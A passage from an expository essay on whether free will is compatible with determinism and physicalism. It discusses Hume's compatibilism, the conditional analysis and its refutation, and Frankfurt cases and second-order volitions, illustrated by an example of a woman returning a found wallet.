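# Determinism and Agency in a Physical World, and Whether Their Apparent Conflict Assumes Cartesian Dualism

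## What determinism, physicalism, dualism and agency mean

The problem of free will and determinism is whether people can choose and control what they do if everything that happens, including their choices, follows by natural law from how things were before. The problem is old, but in its modern form it is discussed alongside the question of how a mind that makes choices can belong to an entirely physical world.

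Suppose Anna finds a wallet on a station bench, containing 300 euros and a driving licence with the owner's address. She is behind on her rent and nobody has seen her, and for some minutes she thinks about keeping the money. Then she thinks about the owner, walks to the address and hands the wallet over. Most people would say that Anna did something, that it was up to her whether to do it, and that she deserves some credit. But her brain is a physical organ, and her walk was a movement of physical limbs. If the state of the world before her birth already settled that she would take that walk, it is not obvious how much of what most people would say is still true.

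### Determinism

Let P be a complete description of the state of the world at some time, and let L be all the laws of nature joined into one statement. Determinism is the thesis that P and L together entail every truth Q about any later time. To say that they entail Q is to say that P and L cannot both be true while Q is false. With a box for "necessarily", this is:

□((P ∧ L) → Q)

If P describes the world in 1900 and Q is "Anna returns the wallet", then Q is true in every possible world with that past and those laws. The whole conditional is necessary, but Q by itself is not, because Anna might have kept the wallet if the world of 1900 had been different.

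*The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) adds to the definition of determinism the rule that a description of the world at one time must not itself state facts about other times. Otherwise, the description of the world in 1900 could include "Anna will one day return a wallet", and determinism would be trivially true. *The Powers of Rational Beings* (van Inwagen, 2009), a later textbook chapter, offers a more vivid test. Suppose God returns the world to its state at noon on 11 March 1893 and lets history run again without interfering. If determinism is true, the same events follow in every detail, however often God repeats this.

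Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a physical and a philosophical reason for considering the state of the whole world, even when only one decision is at issue. The physical reason is that distant events can affect what someone does. If a woman lingers outdoors to look at a bright star, she is responding to light that was still far outside the solar system a month earlier, so the state of the solar system at that time did not fix what she would do. The philosophical reason is that an action's nearby causes include the agent's wishes, memories and perceptions, which look more like good reasons for acting than like a threat to agency, whereas the threat appears when the action follows from the state of the world in 1900.

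Determinism is different from predictability, though people often confuse them, partly because the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict the whole future from knowing every force and position. A deterministic world can be impossible to predict. Hoefer describes an idealised billiard table with a curved obstacle on it, where two shots that differ minutely in direction soon follow very different paths, although Newton's laws fix each path completely. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. Anna's friends may be sure that she would return a wallet, and be right, even in a world where some things happen by chance.

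Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the wallet's return were fated, the wallet would reach its owner even if Anna decided to keep it. Under determinism, her decision is one of the steps by which the earlier state of the world leads to the wallet's return, and without that decision the wallet would stay in her pocket. Some fatalists argue that if it is already true that Anna will return the wallet, then she must. Kadri Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), reports that philosophers generally agree this is a mistake, since a truth about what someone will do is consistent with an ability to do something else. An argument that determinism rules out this ability therefore needs more than a truth about what Anna will do.

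Determinism is also distinct from the claim that every event has a cause. A radioactive sample can cause a detector to click even if nothing made it certain that the detector would click at that moment. Vihvelin notes that almost all older writers treated the two claims as equivalent, and that some of their arguments against incompatibilism depend on this equivalence.

### Physicalism and causal closure

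Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. Philosophers usually explain "fixed" in terms of supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, Donald Davidson popularized the term "supervenience" in the philosophy of mind with his essay "Mental Events" (1970).

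The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point. Making a symmetrical picture lopsided requires adding or removing a dot. Physicalists think that minds depend on the physical world as the symmetry depends on the dots. Physicalism is true of our world if any possible world that duplicates it in every physical respect duplicates it in every respect. A physical duplicate of our world would contain an Anna with the same worry about the rent and the same change of heart. Frank Jackson added that the duplicate must be minimal, containing the physical things and nothing extra. Otherwise, the mere possibility of a world like ours plus some nonphysical stuff that has no effects would refute physicalism about our own.

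This is a modest thesis. It leaves open whether Anna's temptation is identical with a state of her brain or related to it more loosely, and it does not imply that the temptation is unreal. It is also easy to misread, because physicalists and determinists both talk of some facts "fixing" others. Physicalists mean that physical facts fix mental facts, whereas determinists mean that the facts at one time fix the facts at another.

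The usual argument for physicalism starts from causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. When Anna holds out the wallet, her muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of activity in her motor cortex. If closure is true, that chain has no gap for something non-physical to fill. The big bang may have had no cause, so a common formulation in *Varieties of Causal Closure* covers only physical phenomena that have causes. It requires a sufficient cause because a partial one would leave room for a soul to supply the rest. But if the world contains real chance, there may be no sufficient cause for a given atom to decay now. David Papineau's version, one of several that *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares, therefore requires only that the physical causes settle the chances of the effect. On this version, closure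 does not need determinism. Closure still raises its own difficulty, which the Encyclopedia of the Mind (2013) traces to the thought that a sufficient physical cause leaves a non-physical one nothing to do.

### Descartes's dualism

René Descartes held that mind and body are two distinct kinds of thing that act on each other. This view, substance dualism, is hard to reconcile with closure. Gilbert Ryle (1949) gave a hostile but clear summary of it in *Descartes' myth*. Bodies are in space, obey mechanical laws and can be inspected by anyone. None of this is true of minds, each of which is open only to its owner. Ryle thought that Descartes, as a scientist, accepted that mechanics covered everything in space but, as a religious and moral man, could not accept that people differ from clockwork only in being more complicated.

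The classic objection to dualism is that it is hard to see how mind and body could interact. For a dualist, Anna's decision takes place in something that has no location, size or motion, yet it makes her legs move. Causation must also run the other way, since light from the wallet strikes her retina and produces an experience. Ryle observed that these transactions belong neither to the history of the body nor to the history of the mind, so neither introspection nor a laboratory could find them. Closure strengthens the objection, because if the movement of Anna's legs already has a sufficient physical cause, her soul must either duplicate what her brain is already doing or interfere with the physical sequence.

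Dualism has problems, but it offers a simple picture of how Anna could be in charge of her actions, in which she exists outside the sequence of physical events and intervenes in it. Philosophers disagree about whether people who find determinism threatening tacitly assume this picture.

### Agency, free will and moral responsibility

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely have things happen to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts choosing to pick up a cup of coffee with having one's heart beat. Anna's walk to the owner's house is an action, while the quickening of her pulse when she sees the money is something that happens to her. Free will is the control over one's actions that, on the usual view, moral responsibility requires. Being morally responsible for an action means being open to praise or blame for it. A two-year-old who picks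 up the wallet and gives it to its owner has acted, but does not earn the moral credit that Anna does.

An argument against agency, free will or responsibility need not count against all three. If beliefs and decisions never explained what people's bodies do, there would be no agency and therefore no responsibility. Each of us would be a "mere passive observer" of a moving body, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation puts it. An argument that Anna could not have kept the wallet does not threaten her agency in this way. Even if it is sound, she still weighed the rent against the owner's loss and acted on her conclusion. Vihvelin points out that someone might also think free will is compatible with determinism and still deny, on ethical grounds, that anyone is ever responsible for anything.

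Philosophers disagree about what "free will" means. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, complains that the term once had a single technical meaning and that later writers ruined it by adding further requirements. In that earlier sense, people have free will if, when deciding between two incompatible actions, they are sometimes able to perform each of them. His complaint is fair as history. But an advantage of the broader definition, in terms of control, is that it leaves open whether free will includes the ability to do otherwise, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

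### Four combinations

Determinism and physicalism are independent theses, and all four combinations of them are possible.

Both are true in a world like the one Laplace imagined, if Anna's thoughts also supervene on the particles whose motions the laws fix.

Physicalism is true and determinism false in a world where atoms decay by irreducible chance and everything, including minds, supervenes on such physical events. Some philosophers find this combination appealing. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer of Richard Swinburne's *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* leans towards both physicalism about the mind and an indeterminist view of free will, and sees nothing odd in combining them.

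If Anna has an immaterial soul whose every decision follows by strict laws from the earlier states of souls and bodies, then determinism is true and physicalism is false. In that case, P must describe souls as well as physical things. According to Ryle, many theorists after Descartes reached a similar view. They reasoned that since bodies obey rigid mechanical laws, minds must obey rigid non-mechanical laws.

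Determinism and physicalism are both false if Descartes was right. An entry on free will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the will is "so free that it can never be constrained". Swinburne's book defends a similar modern view, in which the soul acts on the body free from deterministic causes.

If Anna had a law-governed soul, her decision would follow from the remote past as strictly as it does in Laplace's world, so having a soul does not by itself exempt her from determinism. One can also reject the soul without accepting determinism.

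### Why quantum mechanics does not settle the question

It is less certain than many people believe that quantum physics has refuted determinism and so removed the problem. Van Inwagen wrote in 2009 that most physicists regard the quantum world as irreversibly indeterministic, but Hoefer points out that the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of non-relativistic quantum mechanics, is normally taken to be deterministic. Chance enters if one adds that the quantum state "collapses" during measurement. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. David Bohm's theory of 1952 gives every particle a definite position and a deterministic law of motion. It matches the standard predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics, but it does not yet replace the quantum field theories of modern particle physics.

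Real chance might also make no difference to Anna. Quantum randomness mostly averages out in large objects, and many philosophers and scientists think that a human organism, like a computer, is deterministic for all practical purposes. Hoefer imagines a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appears somewhere within a vast region of space. Determinism is false in that world, but this shouldn't reduce anyone's worries about freedom.

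Chance might instead affect the decision itself. Van Inwagen describes a woman who will either confess a lie or keep silent, depending on which way a pulse goes at a fork in her brain, and nothing determines which way it goes. It is hard to see how the outcome is up to her, although some incompatibilists who reject dualism have tried to explain how it could be. In any case, the philosophical question is whether free will could exist *if* determinism were true, so an experiment that refuted determinism would not answer it.

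### Two worries and the main positions

One worry about determinism is that it leaves people no alternatives. If the past and the laws of nature entail that Anna returns the wallet, then her keeping it is inconsistent with that past and those laws. It seems to follow that she could not have done otherwise, and van Inwagen and others have tried to prove this formally with the Consequence Argument.

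The other worry is about the source of Anna's decision. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for that decision were in place before she was born, so its ultimate source seems to be those conditions and not her.

Compatibilists hold that free will could exist even if determinism were true, but they need not believe that determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and John Stuart Mill were compatibilists, as were most English-speaking philosophers of the twentieth century. Immanuel Kant called the position a "wretched subterfuge". Compatibilists differ in how they answer the worry that determinism leaves an agent no alternatives. Some argue that a determined agent can do otherwise in the sense that matters for free will, and others argue that free will does not require the ability to do otherwise.

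Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will. Libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics) are incompatibilists who think we have free will and therefore that determinism is false. They may be dualists, like Swinburne, or physicalists. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who think determinism is true, or near enough, and that we lack free will because of it. They are one kind of free will sceptic. Free will sceptics hold that we lack free will, whether because of determinism or for other reasons. Galen Strawson, for example, has argued that nothing like a human being could have free will in any possible world. Vihvelin calls that view impossibilism and counts it separately from incompatibilism, because impossibilists think we would lack free will even in a world full of chance, so determinism is not what deprives us of it.

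## Hume on liberty and necessity

David Hume gave compatibilism its best-known defence, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and then, revised, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In the later version, *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he suspects that a dispute about something as familiar as human action could hardly have lasted two thousand years unless the two sides meant different things by their words. He therefore defines "necessity" and "liberty", and argues that on any sensible definitions everyone already believes in both. His "doctrine of necessity" is, in effect, determinism about human behaviour.

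### Necessity as regularity

Hume begins with physical objects because he thinks it is a mistake to start with the soul and its faculties. When one ball strikes another, we say that the second ball has to move. To find the source of this idea, Hume imagines a world in which no two events are ever alike. Its inhabitants could see one event follow another, but they would never come to think that one produced the other. Our idea of necessity must therefore depend on repetition. Events of one kind always follow events of another kind, which Hume calls constant conjunction, and after enough repetitions the mind infers the later event from the earlier one. He thinks that our idea of necessity contains nothing more, and that we never perceive a force by which a cause compels its effect.

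On this account, human actions are necessary if they regularly follow from people's motives, characters and circumstances, and if we infer one from the other. Hume thinks both conditions are obviously met. If a traveller told us of a country whose people knew nothing of greed, ambition or revenge, we would call him a liar as readily as if he had reported seeing centaurs. A poor craftsman takes his goods to market because he expects to find buyers. A prisoner sees that his gaoler's stubbornness and the prison walls both make escape impossible, and he would rather try to break through the walls than change the gaoler's mind. On the way to the scaffold, he foresees the guards' refusal to release him, the executioner's action and the fall of the axe. Some of these events are choices and others are mechanical, but his mind passes from one to the next without feeling any difference.

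Hume gives an example like Anna's. He writes that someone who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away as to find it untouched an hour later. Anna returned the wallet, but Hume accepts that people with different characters act differently, and those who know Anna's character would have predicted this.

Hume argues that when people surprise us, a hidden cause is at work. A kind man may give a peevish reply because he has a toothache or has missed his dinner. Hume compares this to a stopped clock. A peasant can say only that it often goes wrong, but a clockmaker finds a grain of dust in the mechanism.

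This is weak evidence for determinism. Peter Millican (2023), in *Hume on Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, points out that nobody can isolate a human mind from its body and surroundings and inspect its parts the way a clockmaker can open the clock and inspect its parts. Hume's examples show that conduct is fairly regular, but it could be just as regular in a world with some chance. This hardly weakens his compatibilism, which does not require determinism to be true.

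Hume's claim about matter was the more controversial one. According to Millican, its main target was the theologian Samuel Clarke, who believed in immaterial spirits. Clarke seems to have accepted that human behaviour is predictable in principle, but he denied that this made it necessary. For him, real necessity was what happens when one body hits another and forces it to move. Hume replies that nobody can say what this extra force is, even in bodies. In *The same subject continu'd*, he says that he attributes to matter only the regularity that everyone already grants to the will, and does not attribute to the will the mysterious necessity that people suppose to exist in matter.

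If Hume is right, a determinist need not picture Anna's motives as shoving her towards the owner's house. He adds that morality would be unaffected if he turned out to be wrong about matter, because he would still have ascribed to the mind only what everyone accepts. A physicalist cannot fall back on this. If Anna's mind depends wholly on her brain, then any stronger necessity in matter is present in her brain too. (Some later compatibilists go further and use the idea that laws are only regularities to answer the Consequence Argument.)

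### Two kinds of liberty

Hume then defines liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". We can stay still if we choose to, and we can move if we choose to. He calls this "hypothetical liberty" and says that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. Anna had it at the station, because she would have kept the wallet if she had chosen to and returned it if she had chosen to. This liberty cannot conflict with necessity as Hume understands it, because if Anna's actions depend on her choices, there is a regular connection between them.

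The *Treatise* distinguishes two kinds of liberty, using terms from medieval philosophy. Liberty of spontaneity is the opposite of violence, and people have it when they act from their own will without being forced. Liberty of indifference is the absence of necessity and causes. Determinism rules out liberty of indifference but is compatible with liberty of spontaneity, which Hume says is the only kind we have reason to want.

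Hume gives three reasons why people nevertheless believe in liberty of indifference. One is that the word "necessity" suggests force. When we look back on something we did willingly, we remember no force, so we conclude there was no necessity.

Hume also describes what he calls a false sensation of liberty. He holds that necessity lies partly in an observer's inference from motive to action. People watching Anna make a choice may be able to draw that inference, but she does not predict her own action while she is making up her mind, and her will seems to move easily in either direction. If someone tells her that she could not have done the other thing, she can try it now and succeed. Hume replies that she now has a new motive, the desire to prove that she is free, and that an observer could have predicted this action too. His explanation of the feeling is ingenious, but it does not by itself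 show that the feeling is mistaken, since someone whose choice really was undetermined might feel the same.

Hume's last reason is religion, which he says has been brought into the question unnecessarily. People reject the doctrine of necessity because they think it dangerous, but a dangerous doctrine may still be true.

In the preceding section of the *Treatise*, *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume also notes that people commonly say the mad have no liberty. Yet mad people behave less regularly than sane people, so if liberty were the absence of necessity, the mad should have more of it.

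Scholars disagree about whether liberty of spontaneity and hypothetical liberty are the same. Paul Russell, in *Hume's Lengthy Digression*, distinguishes them with the example of someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. She does what she wants, so she has liberty of spontaneity, but she would fail if she chose to leave, so she lacks hypothetical liberty. Millican thinks that Hume meant the same thing by liberty in the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*: the power to act or not act, as one chooses, which physical restraint takes away.

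On Millican's reading, Hume differs from A. J. Ayer, a twentieth-century compatibilist, over whether threats take away freedom. Suppose a gangster points a gun at a shop assistant and orders him to open the till. Ayer would say that the assistant does not act freely, whereas Hume would say that he does, because he can still obey or refuse, and that we excuse him because obeying was reasonable. Hume's account seems better, since compatibilists who follow Ayer have to explain which pressures remove freedom.

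### Why blame depends on character

Hume also argues that morality depends on necessity. An action is over almost as soon as it happens, so if we blame the person afterwards, it must be because the action came from something lasting in her, such as greed or cruelty. Otherwise, Hume writes, she is as "pure and untainted" after a terrible crime as she was at birth. He finds support in how we ordinarily blame and forgive. We do not blame people for harm they do in ignorance or by accident, and we blame them less for hasty acts than for planned ones. We also forgive those who repent and reform, because the old crime is no longer evidence of their character.

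This seems to go too far, because we also blame people for acting out of character. If Anna had been honest all her life and kept the money only once, her record might soften our judgment, but we would still blame her. Hume could reply that she must have been somewhat greedy to be tempted at all. But if any motive a person acts on counts as part of her lasting character, the requirement that actions come from character excludes very little.

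Dickinson S. Miller, writing as Hobart (1934), developed the argument further in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. Hobart observes that when we reproach ourselves by saying things like "How selfish!", we attribute a trait to ourselves. Libertarians insist that a free act must be the agent's own, but they also deny that her character determines it. Hobart thinks these claims contradict each other. If a decision did not come from anything the agent is or cares about, it would be as if her legs suddenly carried her somewhere she did not prefer to go.

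Hobart does not claim that determinism is true. He allows that there may be small undetermined "swervings" in what we do, but argues that they reduce our freedom to the extent that they occur. He also does not think it demeaning to be predictable. If a friend is alone with £1,000 that belongs to someone else, it is a compliment to say that he will certainly not take it, and closer to an insult to say that because he is a free being, we have no idea what he will do.

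Hume and Hobart are right that an action unconnected with the agent's motives would be a poor candidate for praise or blame. But both assume that an undetermined action does not come from the agent's character. If causes can make their effects likely without guaranteeing them, Anna's honesty might have caused her to return the wallet even though there was some chance that she would keep it. Her action would then have come from her character even though determinism was false. Hume and Hobart therefore establish that responsibility requires actions to have the right causes, but not that those causes must be deterministic. Hobart would probably reply that the remaining element of chance adds nothing to Anna's responsibility, and libertarians need to explain what it does add.

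Hume's position also contains a tension. He removes the fear that causes compel our actions by reducing causation to regular succession, but he also says that blame requires actions to proceed from character. Russell notes that mere regularity may be too weak a link to make an action the agent's own in the way responsibility requires.

Hobart answers the objection that Anna did not choose to be honest by saying that we praise her for returning the wallet, not for having made her character. To make her original character, she would have needed an earlier one to make it with. He adds that the earth bears apples by bearing apple trees, but the trees still bear apples too.

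Hume considers a theological version of the same objection. A man who lights a fuse is responsible for the explosion, however long the fuse is. Likewise, the objection goes, if every human action follows by necessity from the creation, God must be responsible for our crimes. Hume admits that he cannot explain how God would escape responsibility, but denies that human beings would. Our feelings of approval and blame respond to the people around us, and speculation about the universe as a whole does not change them. For example, a man who has lost a large sum to a robber is no less upset if he reflects that everything may be for the best.

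This explains why we would go on blaming one another, but it does not show that we would be justified. Russell thinks Hume was not looking for that kind of justification. On his reading, holding someone responsible means feeling moral approval or disapproval towards her. Uncaused actions could not arouse these feelings, because we could infer nothing from them about the person who acted. So he takes Hume's argument to be psychology, not an analysis of the concept of freedom. Russell sees it as a forerunner of P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which grounds responsibility in attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. He also sees a gap in it, since Hume says little about why small children and the insane are not proper objects of blame.

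### Who does the willing

On a dualist view, Anna's self exists in addition to her wishes and thoughts, and it decides which of them will prevail. Hume reports in *Of personal identity* that whenever he looks inside himself, he finds some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, but never a self that has it. He concludes that a person is a constantly changing bundle of perceptions. Causation largely holds the bundle together, because perceptions produce, modify and destroy one another. He compares the mind to a republic, which can replace its members and even its laws while remaining the same republic.

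Hume uses "the will" to mean only the impression we are conscious of when we knowingly start a new movement or thought, not an inner organ that issues commands. So when Anna decides, her fear about the rent, her thought of the owner and her feeling of resolve are all parts of the system that is Anna. She wills through the activity of these parts, roughly as a republic goes to war through the activity of its members.

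Hume does not use this view of the self in his discussions of liberty, but it strengthens them. A motive can overpower Anna only if she is something separate from her motives. Hobart argues explicitly that the moral self cannot be a slave to its own wishes, because it is "the wishing self". He illustrates the opposing view with a story about villagers who nodded eagerly as their German pastor explained how a locomotive worked, and then asked whether there was not a horse inside. Libertarians, he thinks, do the same when they hear an analysis of deciding and then add an inner self that does the real deciding. That self would also have to decide somehow, so the original question would arise again.

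Blame seems to need a person who persists, which is a problem for Hume because he calls the identity of the mind over time "fictitious". His comparison of the mind to a republic partly answers this, since character could last as a stable pattern of causes and effects even if no single part of the mind did.

### The conditional analysis and its failure

The idea of hypothetical liberty suggests a way for compatibilists to accept that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. Consider two statements:

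(a) Anna could have kept the wallet.

(b) If Anna had chosen to keep the wallet, she would have kept it.

According to the conditional analysis, (a) means the same as (b). Determinism does not threaten (b), which is about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If the analysis is right, determinism does not threaten (a) either.

Hobart defends the analysis by explaining what a power is. A man has the power to turn on a light if it comes on when he makes the right movement, and he still has this power while walking away from the switch. Hobart uses this account to answer the objection that Anna's actual wish to return the wallet made it impossible for her to keep it. He replies that "could" describes the person, not the wish she happens to have. Although that wish could have produced only one decision, Anna could have produced whichever decision she wanted.

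Roderick Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, objected that (b) can be true while (a) is false. Suppose that the following statement is false:

(c) Anna could have chosen to keep the wallet.

If she could not have made that choice, she could not have kept the wallet, whatever would have followed from the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the conditional analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond puppy, she would have done so, because she would not have had the condition. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy, although she plainly was not.

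Adding (c) does not fix the analysis, because (c) also contains the word "could". Analysed in the same way, (c) means that Anna would have chosen to keep the wallet if she had wanted to make that choice. We then have to ask whether she could have wanted to, and the same problem arises.

Philosophers generally regard this as a decisive refutation of the simple analysis. But the counterexample does not establish Chisholm's conclusion that responsibility conflicts with determinism. We can tell from Danielle's condition, without knowing whether determinism is true, that she is unable to choose the blond puppy. Anna has no such condition, so an incompatibilist needs a separate argument that determinism alone would make her unable to choose differently. Chisholm argues that if desires for which a man is not responsible cause his act, he is no more responsible for it than a dam is for giving way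 in a flood. Hume and Hobart would reject the comparison, since a dam has no desires and does not act for reasons.

### What survives

Compatibilists can no longer rely on a quick proof that determined agents can do otherwise, so they have had to look for a better account of ability. Some now explain abilities as dispositions, an approach related to Hume's but more sophisticated.

Much of the rest of the Humean view does not depend on the conditional analysis. Hobart notes that causing someone to act is different from compelling him, since if we persuade a man by giving him reasons, we cause his action but do not force him. This is true even if causation is more than regularity. It is also hard to see how a decision could be more Anna's own by being less connected to what she cares about. And Hume's liberty still distinguishes Anna from a prisoner in chains, whose choices make no difference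 to whether he leaves.

But Hume's definition of liberty does not distinguish Anna from some people whose freedom we doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in the grip of hallucinations who does exactly what she wants, with nothing in her way, and yet does not seem to act of her own free will. Millican raises the same difficulty about addiction and indoctrination. An addict who takes a drug may have full hypothetical liberty, because he would abstain if he chose to. The problem seems to be his relation to the desire that moves him, which Hume's definition does not address.

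## Frankfurt on responsibility and the structure of the will

In 1969, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Defenders and critics of the conditional analysis usually assumed that it does, though they disagreed about whether a determined agent has this ability. In 1971, Frankfurt offered an account of what is wrong with an addict's relation to the desire that moves him.

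### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used the name "principle of alternate possibilities" for the assumption that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. If determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, the principle implies that determinism rules out moral responsibility.

The principle fits many ordinary excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We stop blaming Kurt if we learn that a bully forced him or a neurological disorder compelled him. But people in such situations usually lack other things besides alternatives, and perhaps they are excused because they lack those other things. To test the principle, we need someone who has no alternatives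 but is otherwise normal.

Frankfurt considers Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible. But suppose he acts entirely on his original reasons, although he would have given in to the threat if he had not already made up his mind. Then the threat plays no part in explaining what he does, and it does not seem to excuse him. Frankfurt concludes that we excuse people who act under coercion because the threat made them act, not because it left them no alternative.

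One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore constructs a case that avoids this objection. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* uses a version in which a man called Black wants Jones to kill Smith, but would prefer not to get involved. Black watches Jones closely and is an excellent judge of what he is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against the killing, Black would make him decide to kill Smith and carry it out, perhaps by manipulating his brain. Black never has to intervene, because Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons and does so.

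The argument then runs as follows:

1. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, because Black would have made sure that he did it.
2. Jones is responsible for killing Smith, because Black did nothing and everything happened as it would have if he had not been there.
3. So a person can be responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise.

A machine or a natural force could play Black's role. The argument also applies to praise. If Black had been ready to make Anna return the wallet, but she returned it out of concern for the owner, she would deserve as much credit as if he had not been there.

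The case does not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black's readiness to intervene removes Jones's alternatives without helping to produce his action, whereas in a deterministic world the earlier state of the world both removes his alternatives and helps produce his action. Frankfurt recognizes this and considers replacing the principle with the weaker claim that a person is not responsible if he acted *because* he could not have done otherwise, but he notes that incompatibilists could use this claim just as well. He prefers to say that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Someone who did what he really wanted to do would then have no excuse, even if his action was determined. But Frankfurt gives little argument for this replacement, and an incompatibilist need not accept it.

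### Does Jones really have no alternative?

Frankfurt concedes that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. Defenders of the principle build on this concession. They argue that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but could have avoided killing him *on his own*, and that perhaps this is what he is responsible for. John Martin Fischer, who rejects this defence, called this kind of leftover alternative a "flicker of freedom". Such an alternative is hard to remove, because Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. His face could then have given the other sign, so at least one alternative remains.

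Fischer replies that an alternative must be robust enough to help explain why someone is responsible. A twitch is involuntary, so if the other sign had appeared, Jones would not have chosen to spare Smith or done anything else to his credit. It would be strange if the mere possibility of a twitch made him responsible for the murder. This reply seems right for involuntary signs, but it is less convincing if the sign is something Jones does, such as starting to turn against the plan. If Jones had begun to turn back and Black had then overridden him, Jones would be much less to blame than he is when he kills Smith on his own. So the example works best if Black relies on an early, involuntary sign.

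Robert Kane and David Widerker argue that such a sign leads to a dilemma. If the sign, or the brain state behind it, guarantees that Jones will decide to kill Smith, then something involuntary determines his decision, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible. If the sign is reliable but guarantees nothing, then Jones had an alternative, because he could still have decided to spare Smith after Black had read the sign and relaxed. Frankfurt says in his footnote that nothing earlier needs to determine the sign, but this does not escape the dilemma, which concerns the link between the sign and the decision.

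Carl Ginet defends the principle in a similar way. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Loutensock says that Ginet holds Jones responsible only if Jones could have prevented the sign, and objects that this assumes the principle under dispute. The objection is fair, but a similar one applies to Frankfurt's side if the sign guarantees the decision, because the example then assumes that a determined agent can be responsible.

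Fischer thinks the deterministic version is still useful. He asks incompatibilists to agree only that Black's presence makes no difference to whether Jones is responsible, without assuming at the outset that he is. He concludes that if Jones is not responsible, the reason must be how his decision came about, not his lack of alternatives. Critics answer that in this version the process that determines Jones's decision, not Black, has already removed his alternatives, so the example does not separate the two explanations.

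Alfred Mele and David Robb responded to the dilemma in 1998 with a case that doesn't rely on a prior sign of what the agent will decide. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make Bob decide at a particular moment to steal Ann's car, unless Bob decides on his own to do so at that same moment. The process does not monitor or affect Bob's deliberation, and nothing determines how that deliberation will turn out. At that moment, Bob decides on his own to steal the car. His decision was undetermined, yet he could not have made a different one then. Critics ask how Bob's deliberation, rather than Black's process, can produce the decision if both finish at the same instant. They also ask whether his deliberation is still undetermined in any sense that matters if Black's process blocks every contrary decision.

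Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist who nevertheless rejects the principle, proposed another case. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He can decide against it only if he first thinks harder about the moral reasons. He is able to do so, but it would not guarantee that he decides to be honest. If he did think that hard, a hidden device would make him decide to cheat. Joe doesn't think harder, and he decides to cheat. He could have thought harder, but he had no idea that doing so would have spared him the blame. A defender of the principle can reply that Joe is to blame precisely because he could and should have thought harder.

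Even some compatibilists reject Frankfurt's argument. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin calls it a bad argument that should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense principle. On her view, Black's unused power does not change Jones's abilities. Another argument supports the principle directly. If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if "ought" implies "can", she was able not to rob it. But this argument applies only to blame. If Anna returns a wallet, she deserves praise, though nobody thinks she ought to have done something else.

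Philosophers therefore still disagree about whether Frankfurt cases refute the principle, and the more elaborate cases rely on details about which few people have firm intuitions. But Frankfurt's simplest observation does not depend on those details. If an alternative played no part in what Jones did or why he did it, anyone who thinks the alternative matters to his responsibility needs to explain why.

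### The will a person wants

As Greenspan observes, Frankfurt's first examples concern people who are assumed to act with full freedom, for their own reasons. An addict is a harder case because the irresistible force is one of his own desires, and it does move him. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) deals with such cases by distinguishing levels of desire.

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. A person's "will", in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Anna has a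 second-order volition if she wants her concern for the owner, rather than her worry about the rent, to decide what she does with the wallet.

Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and some adults may be too. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. For Frankfurt, caring about one's own will distinguishes persons from other creatures.

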